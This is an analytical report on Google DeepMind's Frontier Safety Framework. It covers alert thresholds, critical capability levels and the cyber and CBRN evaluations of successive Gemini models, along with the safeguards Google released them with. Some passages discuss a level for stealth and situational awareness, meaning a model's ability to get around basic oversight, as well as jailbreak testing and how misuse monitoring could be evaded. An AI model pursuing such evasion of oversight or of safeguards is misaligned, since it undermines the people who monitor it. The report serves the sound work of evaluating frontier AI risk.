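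The TCL for CBRN covers the same kind of attacker as the CCL but a lower degree of harm, so a model close to the CCL has almost certainly reached the TCL already. Whichever reading of the alert passage is right, Google must now apply and review safeguards for these threats at roughly the point where the safeguards reading would require them. The GovAI reviewer welcomed this change but pointed out that Google hasn't explained the boundary between "significant" and "severe" harm, which determines the process a model has to go through.

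The other TCL concerns stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out and use details of its own situation. Google used nearly the same definition for a CCL in version 2.0. In version 3.0, it called that CCL illustrative and set no rules for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 ranks it lower, as a TCL, but requires Google to carry out periodic risk assessments that include high-risk uses inside the company. Google can accept the risk without further safeguards if it judges that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The GovAI reviewer called the definition "notably vague" and could not tell which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

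Google has set no TCL for cyberattacks. It says it may add TCLs for other risks as its analysis develops, but its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, published six months after version 3.1, has TCL assessments only for CBRN threats and loss of control. Google still addresses the risk without a TCL, and the same report includes tests of the model's safeguards against cyber misuse.

Google widened this gap in version 3.0 by removing the lower of its two CCLs for cyberattacks. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 had one CCL for severe attacks on well-defended or critical targets and another, "Cyber autonomy level 1", for attacks on organisations with weak security, such as deleting their data or disabling their systems. In version 2.0, a model reached the lower CCL if it could drastically cut the cost of such attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish. Version 3.0 kept only the CCL for high-impact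 attacks. Flynn and colleagues explained that Google had sharpened its definitions to pick out the threats that need "the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies".

A model could let a criminal gang attack hundreds of small firms cheaply without adding enough expected harm to count as "severe". Under version 2.0, such a model might have reached a CCL and needed a safety case before general availability. Under version 3.1, it would reach neither a CCL nor a TCL for cyberattacks, so Google would deem its risk acceptable under the framework. Google's other policies may still call for safeguards, but the framework requires no formal review of them.

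For cyberattacks, the alert passage is the only part of the framework that calls for a special response before a model reaches the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro's alert, which started the dispute, was for cyberattacks, and whether it requires safeguards is still unsettled.

### The critics and Google's reasons for flexibility

Critics saw the problem with the wording as soon as Google published the first version. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the word "commit" did not appear in it. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, repeated the point and agreed with his overall assessment, calling the document "weak and unambitious". Mowshowitz was still glad that Google had published a framework, because people can criticise and improve a plan only once they have seen it.

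Mowshowitz at first took the framework for a firmer promise than it was, summarising it as a commitment to halt development and deployment if a model reached a CCL before the safeguards were in place. Google had promised either a halt or additional protocols, to be triggered by the alert rather than the CCL. Later in the same review he was more cautious, writing that Google had "mitigation levels" but "no mitigation plans", and he could not tell what the company would do when a model became dangerous. Google had conceded much of this in version 1.0, where it listed matching CCLs to levels of safeguard as future work.

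Two years later, the GovAI reviewer judged version 3.1 a "meaningful improvement" but said it still relied too much on Google's internal judgement. Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed", but does not specify when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. A similar promise from Google would be especially useful for alerts, because much depends on how far the model is from the CCL, which Google alone judges.

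Google has given several reasons for not committing to specific safeguards in advance. The science is young, and the company expects to change its approach as it learns more. A dangerous ability can be hard to separate from a useful one, as Google noted in version 1.0, so a fixed safeguard might block legitimate work. Strict security also slows innovation, and Google argues that it has limited benefit to society if other developers leave similar models poorly protected. Since version 3.0, Google has described proportionality as "central" to its decisions about whether a safeguard has reduced a risk enough.

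These are good reasons not to fix the exact safeguards years ahead. A rule written in May 2024 about which filters to use would probably have become outdated. The argument about rivals is more doubtful, because a company that leads its field, as Google said it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, cannot show that its own model adds no risk by pointing to a rival's weaker protections.

None of Google's reasons explains why it stopped saying who approves a response plan, or why it doesn't promise to publish, even in general terms, how far a model is from the CCL. Google could do both and still choose different safeguards for each model. It could also promise to have a response plan in operation before releasing a model publicly, or to explain the delay, without deciding in advance what the plan must contain.

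## Cyber alerts from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the latest models

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 in the spring of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reached it too, and Google reported the same alert for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. Each time, Google concluded that the model was still below the critical capability level (CCL). But over those seventeen months Google also reworded the CCL, changed its tests and added safeguards, so the alert does not mean quite the same thing for each model.

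### What the CCL measures

In the first half of 2025, a model reached this CCL if its help cut the overall cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. To judge how close a model is, Google estimates where attackers spend their money, using a method it explained in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google divides an attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage. Its researchers studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and self-spreading "worms". For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what each phase had cost the attackers, and Google's researchers estimated how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate.

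A tenfold cut in cost is a demanding standard. If phase i costs cᵢ and the model saves a fraction sᵢ of that cost, the attacker still pays the sum of cᵢ(1 − sᵢ) over all the phases, and the model reaches the CCL only if that sum is at most a tenth of the original total. In a hypothetical $1 million attack, a model might do six of the seven phases for free but give no help with the seventh, which costs $150,000. The total cost would fall by a factor of 6.7, leaving the model below the CCL. Any phase that makes up more than a tenth of the cost can keep a model below the CCL on its own. Hard tasks are therefore more informative to Google than easy ones, because they are where attackers still need expensive people.

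Under the wording Google adopted in September 2025, a model reaches the CCL if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends on the cost of attacks, how many people attempt them, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The new CCL is therefore not simply higher or lower than the old one, since a fivefold saving might be enough if it brought in many new attackers, while a tenfold saving might not be if it only helped a few groups that were already well funded.

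Google said it made the change because the new method assesses real-world harm more directly, while the old one looked mainly at a model's capability in isolation. That seems right, but outsiders no longer have a number to dispute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google belongs, writes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that clear thresholds are hard to set in this area because new vulnerabilities keep appearing while defenders patch old ones.

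### The Gemini 2.5 scores

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on two suites of "capture-the-flag" challenges. In this kind of test, the model has to get past the defences of a system built for the purpose and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that it succeeded. The first suite, for "autonomous offense", had 102 challenges, most of them easy. The second, which Google now calls its "key skills" benchmark, has 50 challenges that Google developed with an outside partner. It covers four abilities that a serious attacker needs:

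- reconnaissance, which means finding information and applying it to an attack;
- developing software for an attack;
- using existing tools, both common and specialised;
- operational security, or staying hidden during and after the attack.

Google graded the challenges in both suites as easy, medium or hard. A hard challenge in the key-skills benchmark is at the level of an experienced professional. The table gives the scores from the model card that Google updated in May 2025 and from the November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro.

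| Model | Autonomous offence suite | Key-skills benchmark | Newer end-to-end challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 75/76 easy, 10/13 medium, 1/13 hard | 6/8 easy, 11/28 medium, 4/12 hard | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | | 5/8 easy, 13/28 medium, 4/12 hard | |
| Gemini 2.5 models as a group | | 6/12 hard | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Retired | 11/12 hard | 0/13 |

The March version solved nearly all the easy challenges in the first suite but only one of the 13 hard ones. On the key-skills benchmark, it solved a third of the hard challenges. Google found that the model had reached neither this CCL nor the lower one for attacks on weakly defended organisations. Google later dropped the lower CCL.

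Google repeated part of the testing on the May version and got nearly the same result. That version solved 22 of the graded key-skills challenges, against 21 for the March version, and the same number of hard ones. It was noticeably better at programming, scoring 75.6% on a code-writing benchmark, up from 70.4% for the March version, so better coding did not bring a matching gain in hacking.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a variant that uses more computing power on each problem, also reached the alert threshold in August 2025. Google again found the model below the cyber CCL, but could not at first rule out that it had reached the CCL for weapons. The score of 6/12 for the Gemini 2.5 models as a group comes from the report on Gemini 3 Pro. By then the group included Deep Think and later versions of 2.5 Pro, which may account for the two extra challenges.

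### Why the scores are not strictly comparable

Google counts a challenge as solved if the model captures the flag in at least one attempt, so the number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose a model succeeds on a particular challenge once in a hundred tries on average. Its chance of being credited with that challenge after N attempts is 1 − 0.99ᴺ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Model that had this many attempts |
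|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro (10 to 30) |
| 50 | 39% | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, on hard tasks |
| 75 | 53% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 100 | 63% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 200 | 87% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Some of the apparent progress from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 may therefore come from extra attempts. Extra attempts can't explain the jump to Gemini 3 Pro, which had fewer than 2.5 Pro. But Google let Gemini 3 Pro take more than the 40 steps per attempt that earlier models had, and gave it a web search tool and a better way of reading long files. Google acknowledged that these changes rule out a strict comparison, and said that it cares more about measuring its newest models accurately than about keeping the test constant.

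That is the right priority for safety, since attackers will not hold back tools. However, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from what the testers added.

"Solved" also means less than it sounds, because the scoring rule gives a model that succeeds once in 75 attempts the same credit as one that succeeds every time. An attacker who can run the model cheaply and retry unnoticed may need only one success. Against a live target with alarms, the 74 failures could alert defenders and matter more than the success.

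### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder challenges

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key-skills challenges in November 2025. In two of them, it found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's specialists read the records of those attempts and counted both as solved because they thought the model could probably have succeeded without a shortcut.

A benchmark on which a model scores 11 out of 12 can't measure much further progress. The problem extended beyond Google. Slater told Axios that his company, which tests AI systems by attacking them, had found public cybersecurity benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. He wanted the next generation of benchmarks to measure whether models can carry out longer attacks, and at what cost.

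Google had expected this and already commissioned 13 harder challenges from the same partner. Many of the older challenges test one bottleneck task, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The new ones simulate a whole attack, in which the model might have to scout a network, exploit one weakness, map the machines behind it and then exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from start to finish, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

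The 0/13 score is decent evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably carry out this sort of attack alone, although Google called the result preliminary. Google gave the model 75 attempts at each challenge on the older set. If it did the same here, a success rate of even 4% on any one challenge would have produced at least one success 95% of the time.

This result is weaker evidence about the CCL, which concerns help for human attackers. A model that completes three of four stages and then fails scores zero on the new challenges, but it might be very valuable to a criminal who can do the fourth stage. Google itself says that partial automation of the key skills can make sophisticated attacks cheaper. Google did not publish how many stages Gemini 3 Pro completed, which would have shown more about the model's distance from the CCL than the number of complete attacks.

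The same report seems inconsistent about the alert threshold. Google wrote that the rise from six hard challenges to 11 "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", which implies that six was not enough. But the Gemini 2.5 models had already triggered the alert, and elsewhere Google wrote that the threshold "continues to be met". Perhaps the Gemini 2.5 alert was based on other tests that Google has since retired. Or Google may have raised the threshold when it revised the framework, and Gemini 3 Pro was strong enough to cross the new one as well. In that case, the alerts of April and November 2025 used different thresholds.

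### The model cards of 2026

After November 2025, Google's model cards had much less to say about cyberattacks.

In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and had reached the alert threshold, but did not provide the level of help that the CCL requires. Google gave no scores. It also reported that the model's Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary model after accounting for the cost of the extra computing, and that spending more on the mode did not reveal any higher capability. If a model is dangerous partly because it makes attacks cheaper, a mode that costs more and achieves no more does not add to the threat.

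For Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, Google relied mostly on its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), the newer model "excels at agents and coding" but was not materially more capable in the areas the framework covers. That claim needed checking because those skills are close to what an attacker wants. Google ran additional cyber tests because earlier models had reached the alert. It reported that the model was below the CCL but did not say whether it had reached the alert.

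Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert in August. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) covers this in two sentences, which say that the model had reached the alert but not the CCL and that Google continued to deploy mitigations. The same card gives more detail on weapons, summarising what expert testers extracted and why Google thought it fell short. Outsiders had reason to want similar detail on cyberattacks, because the model scored 65.3% on a test of long software engineering tasks, up from 48.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash a few weeks earlier. Such a gain does not always carry over to hacking, as the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows, but nobody outside Google can tell whether this one did without a cyber score. Google promised a full framework report on the model "shortly".

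### What Google did after each alert

The public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks when Google reported the first alert, and Google was still putting in place its response plan of more frequent tests and faster work on mitigations. Google's list of safeguards for the model included filtered training data, training on human feedback and safety filters in its products, but nothing aimed specifically at cyberattacks. The list was not exhaustive, so such safeguards may have existed. Even so, the critics' argument that protection came after release is strongest for this model.

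The position had changed by the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released with precautionary safeguards specifically against cyber misuse. Google said the model should refuse if an answer would concretely help an attack, but may answer if the information is abstract or could come from a textbook. It may also analyse publicly known exploits, discuss defensive programming, and answer general questions about offensive techniques if they concern no particular target and the answer is easy to find online. Testers inside and outside Google kept trying to get round these limits.

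| Model | Google's finding | What Google said it did | Safeguards at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Alert reached, CCL not reached | More frequent tests, faster work on mitigations | General ones; response plan still under way in spring |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Continued to deploy mitigations | Yes, including ones for cyber misuse |
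| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Alert reached, CCL not reached | More tests, continued to deploy mitigations | Google referred readers to its report on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | CCL not reached | More tests | Google referred readers to the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Continued to deploy mitigations | Yes, "updated" ones for cyber misuse |

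Google seems to have kept its promise about testing. It ran cyber tests on at least seven models or versions between March 2025 and August 2026, or about one every three months. Since the tests roughly followed Google's release schedule, it is hard to say how many it would have run without the alert.

The promise about mitigations is harder to assess. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies safety and security mitigations before models reach CCLs as part of its "standard model development approach". If so, "we continue to deploy mitigations" might describe what would have happened anyway. The rules for Gemini 3 Pro went further by addressing cyberattacks specifically. Gemini 3.6 Flash shipped in July 2026 with "enhanced" safeguards against cyber misuse, according to a Google statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026).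 Google updated the safeguards again for Gemini 3.7 Flash three weeks later.

The evidence that the safeguards work is weak. Google assessed that those on Gemini 3 Pro "substantially reduce the risk posed", but published no figures, such as how often testers got past them. In the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google said it was still working to improve areas including resistance to jailbreaks.

Google did not publish the response plan in any of these cards or in the report on Gemini 3 Pro. Its fullest description of the plan in these documents is one sentence from spring 2025, and the phrase "response plan" does not appear in the later ones. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind refers readers to its safety reports for its "mitigation plans". In July 2026 the page listed only one, the Gemini 3 Pro report, which covers safeguards already in place. It contains no schedule, no description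 of what Google would add if the next model were stronger, and no condition under which Google would hold a model back. Readers can check that safeguards existed from November 2025 onwards, but not whether they were the ones Google had planned.

### Gemini 4 and early access for defenders

With Gemini 4, Google began to limit who could use a new model first. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. These users got the model without its usual guardrails, since people looking for flaws in their own software need many of the same answers as attackers. Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide.

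Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Gemini 4 Carbon followed the same pattern in late October. Google made both models generally available 13 days after announcing them. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described Carbon as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities.

Giving defenders a head start is a safeguard that, unlike refusals and filters, still helps if someone later jailbreaks the public version, because defenders will have fixed some of the flaws by then. Its value depends on how many flaws the chosen defenders can find and fix in 13 days, and on how carefully Google vets the people who get a version without guardrails.

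The restricted launch suggests that Google now regards the cyber abilities of its best models as a practical concern, whether or not they have reached the CCL. It does not show that either model had reached it. Google can stage a release whenever it likes, and finding one serious flaw, even in hospital software, is far from making whole attacks dramatically cheaper.

Google's documentation improved with Argon too. Its October 2026 safety report has about seven pages on cyberattacks, with separate parts on the CCL, on getting the model to perform at its best, and on outside tests. Other parts cover how much cyber misuse the safeguards catch and how well they withstand jailbreaks, evidence that was missing for Gemini 3 Pro. Carbon was a step back in one respect, because Google DeepMind's list of model cards had no entry for it in late November 2026, about two weeks after its general release.

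### Whether outside tests support Google

Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro reached conclusions similar to Google's. They found the model was faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form) and using tools for a well-defined purpose. It did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. This fits a model that had passed the alert threshold but not the CCL.

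The support is limited, though, because Google's own cybersecurity team analysed the outside results and judged them consistent with its own, and the public has only Google's summary. A commenter on thezvi could not see why Google left the testers unnamed, since named testers could at least confirm the basic facts and say whether anything had alarmed them. Google also does not say in the summary whether the testers considered the CCL itself, and its statement that "Hard tasks remain more difficult" would be true of almost any model.

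According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models in 2023 could do cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. In 2025 they began to complete expert tasks that typically require ten years or more. Google's first cyber alert also came in 2025, so it reflected a change that was visible outside the company, although the report is not a verdict on Gemini.

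The AI Security Institute has also run tests similar to Google's newer challenges. It built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The same model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

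These results concern another company's model and a different test, so they do not contradict Google's finding. But they make Gemini 3 Pro's zero out of 13 less reassuring, because a model that can do the separate pieces of an attack may be only a generation or two from completing one. The institute also reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 steps. A similar figure for a Gemini model would let outsiders track its progress toward the CCL, whereas a count of complete attacks may stay at zero until shortly before the model gets there.

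### Whether a standing alert still warns of anything

An alert is supposed to mean that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Gemini models have been through several assessments since the first alert, and Google has not reported that any of them, up to Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached the CCL.

Slow progress is the least plausible explanation. Gemini models went from solving four hard challenges to solving 11 in eight months, a large gain even allowing for the later model's better tools. UK AISI saw rapid progress across the industry over the same period.

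The buffer may instead have been wider than necessary. If models have made several rounds of progress without closing the gap between the alert and the CCL, then Google placed the alert early, which is an error on the safe side. An early alert would also fit Google's 2025 description of its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the CCLs.

The third possibility is that the definition of the CCL changed. Google judged the Gemini 2.5 models by a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack and Gemini 3 Pro by severe expected harm. Nobody outside the company can say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the CCL as defined in April 2025, because Google did not report a result under that definition. The model solved 11 of 12 professional-level challenges, which makes it plausible. But its failure on the end-to-end challenges suggests that it would not have, since needing a skilled person for even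 one phase of an attack keeps the cost up.

Probably the buffer was wide and the definition changed as well. The evidence does not allow anyone to say how much each contributed.

Even if the alert stays on for years, it is worth having inside Google because it stops the company from clearing a new model based on an older model's results. Gemini 3.5 Flash is the clearest example. Google ran new tests on it only for cyberattacks and relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results for every other risk.

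The alert threshold has lost most of its value as a signal to the public. An alert only shows whether a model has reached the threshold, so once every leading model has done so, a further alert can't distinguish a model barely past it from one about to reach the CCL. Google could fix this by adding a second threshold closer to the CCL. A natural choice would be the first complete success on one of the 13 newer challenges, or completion of a set share of their stages.

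The latest alert may also be more serious than the first. If Google meant the phrase "marginally earlier" in version 3.1 literally, Gemini 3.7 Flash was much nearer to the CCL than Gemini 2.5 Pro had been. Google released the newer model to the public with two sentences of explanation.

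## Alerts for biological and other risks: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and after

Each time Google reported a cyber alert, it also reported that the model was below the critical capability level (CCL). But according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Deep Think, released on 1 August 2025, had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and Google could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL for such help.

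Under version 2.0 of the framework, a model reached this CCL, "CBRN Uplift Level 1", if it could significantly assist "a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The increase is relative to someone who has no generative AI. Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures that can be used for both ordinary science and weapons.

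Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. It scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 60.7% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, against 31.6% for Pro. Google said it ran the full set of dangerous-capability tests because of "exceptional differences" between the two models.

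### What the CBRN tests found

Google DeepMind began with multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks in biology and chemistry. It shuffled the answers and repeated each benchmark 100 times to reduce the effect of luck. Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on all three, though high scores on such tests don't show that a model would help in practice.

The open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Some were questions a layperson might ask, and others called for a doctorate and years of experience. Specialists judged how accurate and complete the answers were and whether someone could act on them. Deep Think often answered in more detail than earlier models had on the same prompts, and some of its answers were realistic in practice. But it did not reliably get a user past all the main obstacles to an attack.

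Google then brought in eight internal and seven external experts for red-teaming. They worked through scenarios that Google had chosen because of early signs from its regular tests, and looked at every stage of an attack from the position of someone with few resources. Google surveyed them on how much the model would raise such a person's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought the model helped substantially more than searching the web with some parts of an attack, but disagreed about how likely the attack was to succeed without it.

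Independent groups also tested the model with their own methods. They found better planning and some specific, usable technical help, but also inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would notice. They had only interim results when Google released Deep Think, and Google had not finished its own assessment of the CCL either.

### Why expert judgement decided the finding

Google DeepMind named the expert red-teaming, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for the alert. A benchmark score could hardly have replaced the red-teaming, because a benchmark measures what a model knows, while the CCL concerns a change in what a person can do. To infer that change from a score, someone has to judge which steps amateurs fail at and whether the model would get them past those steps.

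Experts who agree about what the model can do may still disagree about whether it has reached the CCL. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an amateur has a 20% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 1% chance of completing the last. The chance of completing all four is 0.008%. If a model raises the first three chances to 80% but gives no help with the last stage, the overall chance rises to about 0.5%. One expert might call this 64-fold increase substantial, while another might say that little has changed because 99 out of 100 amateurs who reach the last stage would still fail. Google found that Deep Think gave uplift in "some stages of some harm journeys", which could support either view.

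The red-teaming evidence had weaknesses. The panel was small, with fifteen people, more than half of them internal, and Google published neither their estimates nor how much they varied. Experts may also overrate a model's value to amateurs, because an expert can discard a wrong answer that an amateur would follow. On the other hand, a real attacker could spend months with the model. Google withheld its attack scenarios to prevent misuse, which is reasonable for this subject, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether the panel looked at the right obstacles.

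### What Google did before launch

At launch, Google offered Deep Think in the Gemini app to subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, with a limit on daily prompts. Free users had no access. Google DeepMind described these safeguards:

- The model and the system around it block answers that would materially help with a CBRN attack, and the limits on use make it harder to extract such help piece by piece.
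- An automated system reviews how people use the model and flags possible misuse, and human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, check what it flags.
- Google can disable the accounts of people who seriously misuse the model.
- Red teams keep trying to get round the safeguards, both with jailbreaks that work on any question and with ones made for a single question.
- Security for the model's weights matched Level 2 on RAND's scale, as version 2.0 recommended for this CCL.

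Google also wrote a safety case based on the safeguards and the red-team results, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before launch.

The monitoring relies on having many chances to notice an attacker, because making a weapon takes a long time and would need many exchanges with the model. If it caught only 5% of suspicious conversations, it would still catch at least one in a series of 50 about 92% of the time. That assumes each conversation has an independent chance of detection, which is optimistic, since a disguise that works once will probably work again. The monitoring also runs offline, which lets Google use slower and more powerful methods, but only after the model has answered, so Google has to prevent immediate harm by blocking answers.

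Google did not publish the safety case or any figures on how well the safeguards worked, and the security measures were already in place before the alert. Still, Google did more than version 2.0 clearly required. A safety case was due at "general availability", and Google could have argued that a launch limited to its highest-paying subscribers did not yet qualify, but it held the review anyway.

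### Whether the alert or the unresolved CCL brought the safeguards

Google's response to this alert was much stronger than its response to the first cyber alert four months earlier.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Finding on the CCL | Not reached | Could not rule out |
| First published | 34 days after public launch | Day of launch |
| Safeguards aimed at the danger | None described in the spring 2025 cards | In place at launch |
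| Safety case | None mentioned | Reviewed before launch |
| Early access | Free app users within four days | Subscribers to the top plan, with limits |

Supporters of the safeguards reading of the framework can cite the second column as proof that an alert calls for protection before release. But the cases differed in both the risk area and the finding on the CCL, and either difference could explain the stronger response.

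The Deep Think card offers a better comparison, because the model had reached two alert thresholds on the same day under the same version of the framework. For CBRN, where it was unresolved whether the model had reached the CCL, Google DeepMind described each layer of protection and a reviewed safety case. For cyberattacks, where it judged that the model was below the CCL, it wrote only that it had deployed mitigations and was testing more often. If an alert alone required the full process, the cyber alert should have had a safety case too.

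The two cases still differ in subject, and Google may simply be more cautious about weapons of mass destruction than about hacking. However, Google wrote that it took a precautionary approach to CBRN safeguards "since we cannot rule out" that the model had reached the CCL. Three months later, it made this a general rule in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think is therefore good evidence that Google treats a CCL as reached when it can't rule that out, but much weaker evidence that Google thinks an alert alone requires safeguards before release.

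Anthropic had acted on the same principle when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop CBRN weapons. It too called this a precaution, not a finding that the model was dangerous.

The case still helps Google's critics in one way. When Google launched a model that had just reached an alert, it already had safeguards for a specific danger and a review of them. That makes it harder to argue that an alert comes too late in development for a company to finish its response before release. It doesn't prove that Google could have done the same for cyberattacks in March 2025, since the two kinds of misuse need different filters and specialists.

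### How Google settled the question

Google answered the open question in November 2025, in one sentence of its report on Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote that it could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". Google published no evidence for this conclusion and did not say when it finished the analysis, what new tests it ran or whether the outside testers agreed.

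Google had to decide on the August precautions before it knew the answer, so the answer doesn't make them a mistake. But outsiders have reason to want the evidence behind it, because Google changed the definition of the CCL in September, after the question arose but before it was answered.

Under the new wording, a model reaches the CCL if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help in "reference scenarios" to add expected harm at severe scale. This could make the CCL easier to reach, because the definition now covers some people with more resources, who need less help to succeed. It could also make the CCL harder to reach, because the harm must still be severe after Google allows for how likely an attack is. For example, a model that greatly improved an amateur's slim chances of success might have met the old definition but not the new one.

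Google didn't say explicitly which definition it used to judge Deep Think. It probably used the old one, since it mentioned the updated framework only in the next sentence, about Gemini 3 Pro.

### Later CBRN findings

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold in November 2025, although it was newer than Deep Think. Google reported that the model did notably better than Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA, a routine laboratory technique, and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Its answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate but added little to what is on the web and lacked the detail an amateur would need. Expert red teams found minimal uplift in all four areas, mostly time saved.

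The outside testers reached similar conclusions. Those who worked on chemical and biological risks found that the model might save time for people with technical training, but that it gave people with less training minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Those who worked on radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory work for a biological scenario, some with AI models and others with only the internet. The trial tests how a model's answers affect what people can do, including the hands-on skill that written tests miss. This is a better design than asking experts to estimate an amateur's chances, but the Gemini model in the trial was 2.5 Pro and Google gave no figures from the trial, so the results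 cannot settle much about Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro.

In February 2026 Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode and again found it below the alert threshold, but described its answers in more worrying terms. Gemini 3 Pro had been "occasionally actionable", while the new model could give "highly accurate and actionable" information. Google still found that it did not give enough new and complete detail for the critical stages of an attack.

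Two later models did not trigger the alert that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered, though one of them was tested in the same kind of mode. The models are unlikely to have become less capable. The most likely explanation is that Google changed the definition and with it the alert threshold. Google described the revised framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Better tests may also have shown that the first alert came too early. Without the estimates from either round of red-teaming, readers cannot tell how much of the change came from better measurement and how much from a more lenient standard.

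Although Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold, Google still launched it with CBRN safeguards as a precaution, and kept them for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This complicates both readings of the framework, since neither required targeted safeguards for a model below the threshold. For CBRN risks, the absence of an alert seems to have changed the formal process more than the protection people got. Google described a safety case and a review by a named council for Deep Think, but for Gemini 3 Pro it wrote only that it had approved the launch through its "internal decision making processes".

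In April 2026, Google added a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for CBRN threats, which restored a formal step for such models. Google's earlier findings could not show whether a model had reached this lower level, because a model can reach the TCL while staying below the alert for the CCL. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google relied on the February results for Gemini 3.1 Pro in every area except cyberattacks. To show that the newer model had not reached the TCL either, Google would have had to re-examine those results against that level.

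Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against the CCL and the TCL separately in October 2026. A model in Deep Think's position that had reached the TCL would now need reviewed safeguards before external release, whether or not it had also reached the CCL.

Gemini 4 Carbon was one of the strongest models on the market, but its missing model card left a gap in the CBRN record. Constantin reported that Carbon had scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a leading index of AI capability.

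### AI research

Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all stayed below the alert thresholds for AI research, manipulation and misalignment. The table gives their main results.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, average (a good human-written solution scores 1) | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
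| Manipulation, largest odds ratio against a non-AI baseline | Not in the framework | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Situational awareness challenges solved | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 | Nearly 100% success on three that no earlier model solved consistently |
| Stealth challenges solved | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |

The AI research score comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven engineering tasks that take a person several hours each. Google leaves out two of them because they need internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro's best result was on speeding up a program for training a language model. Google reported that the model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94.

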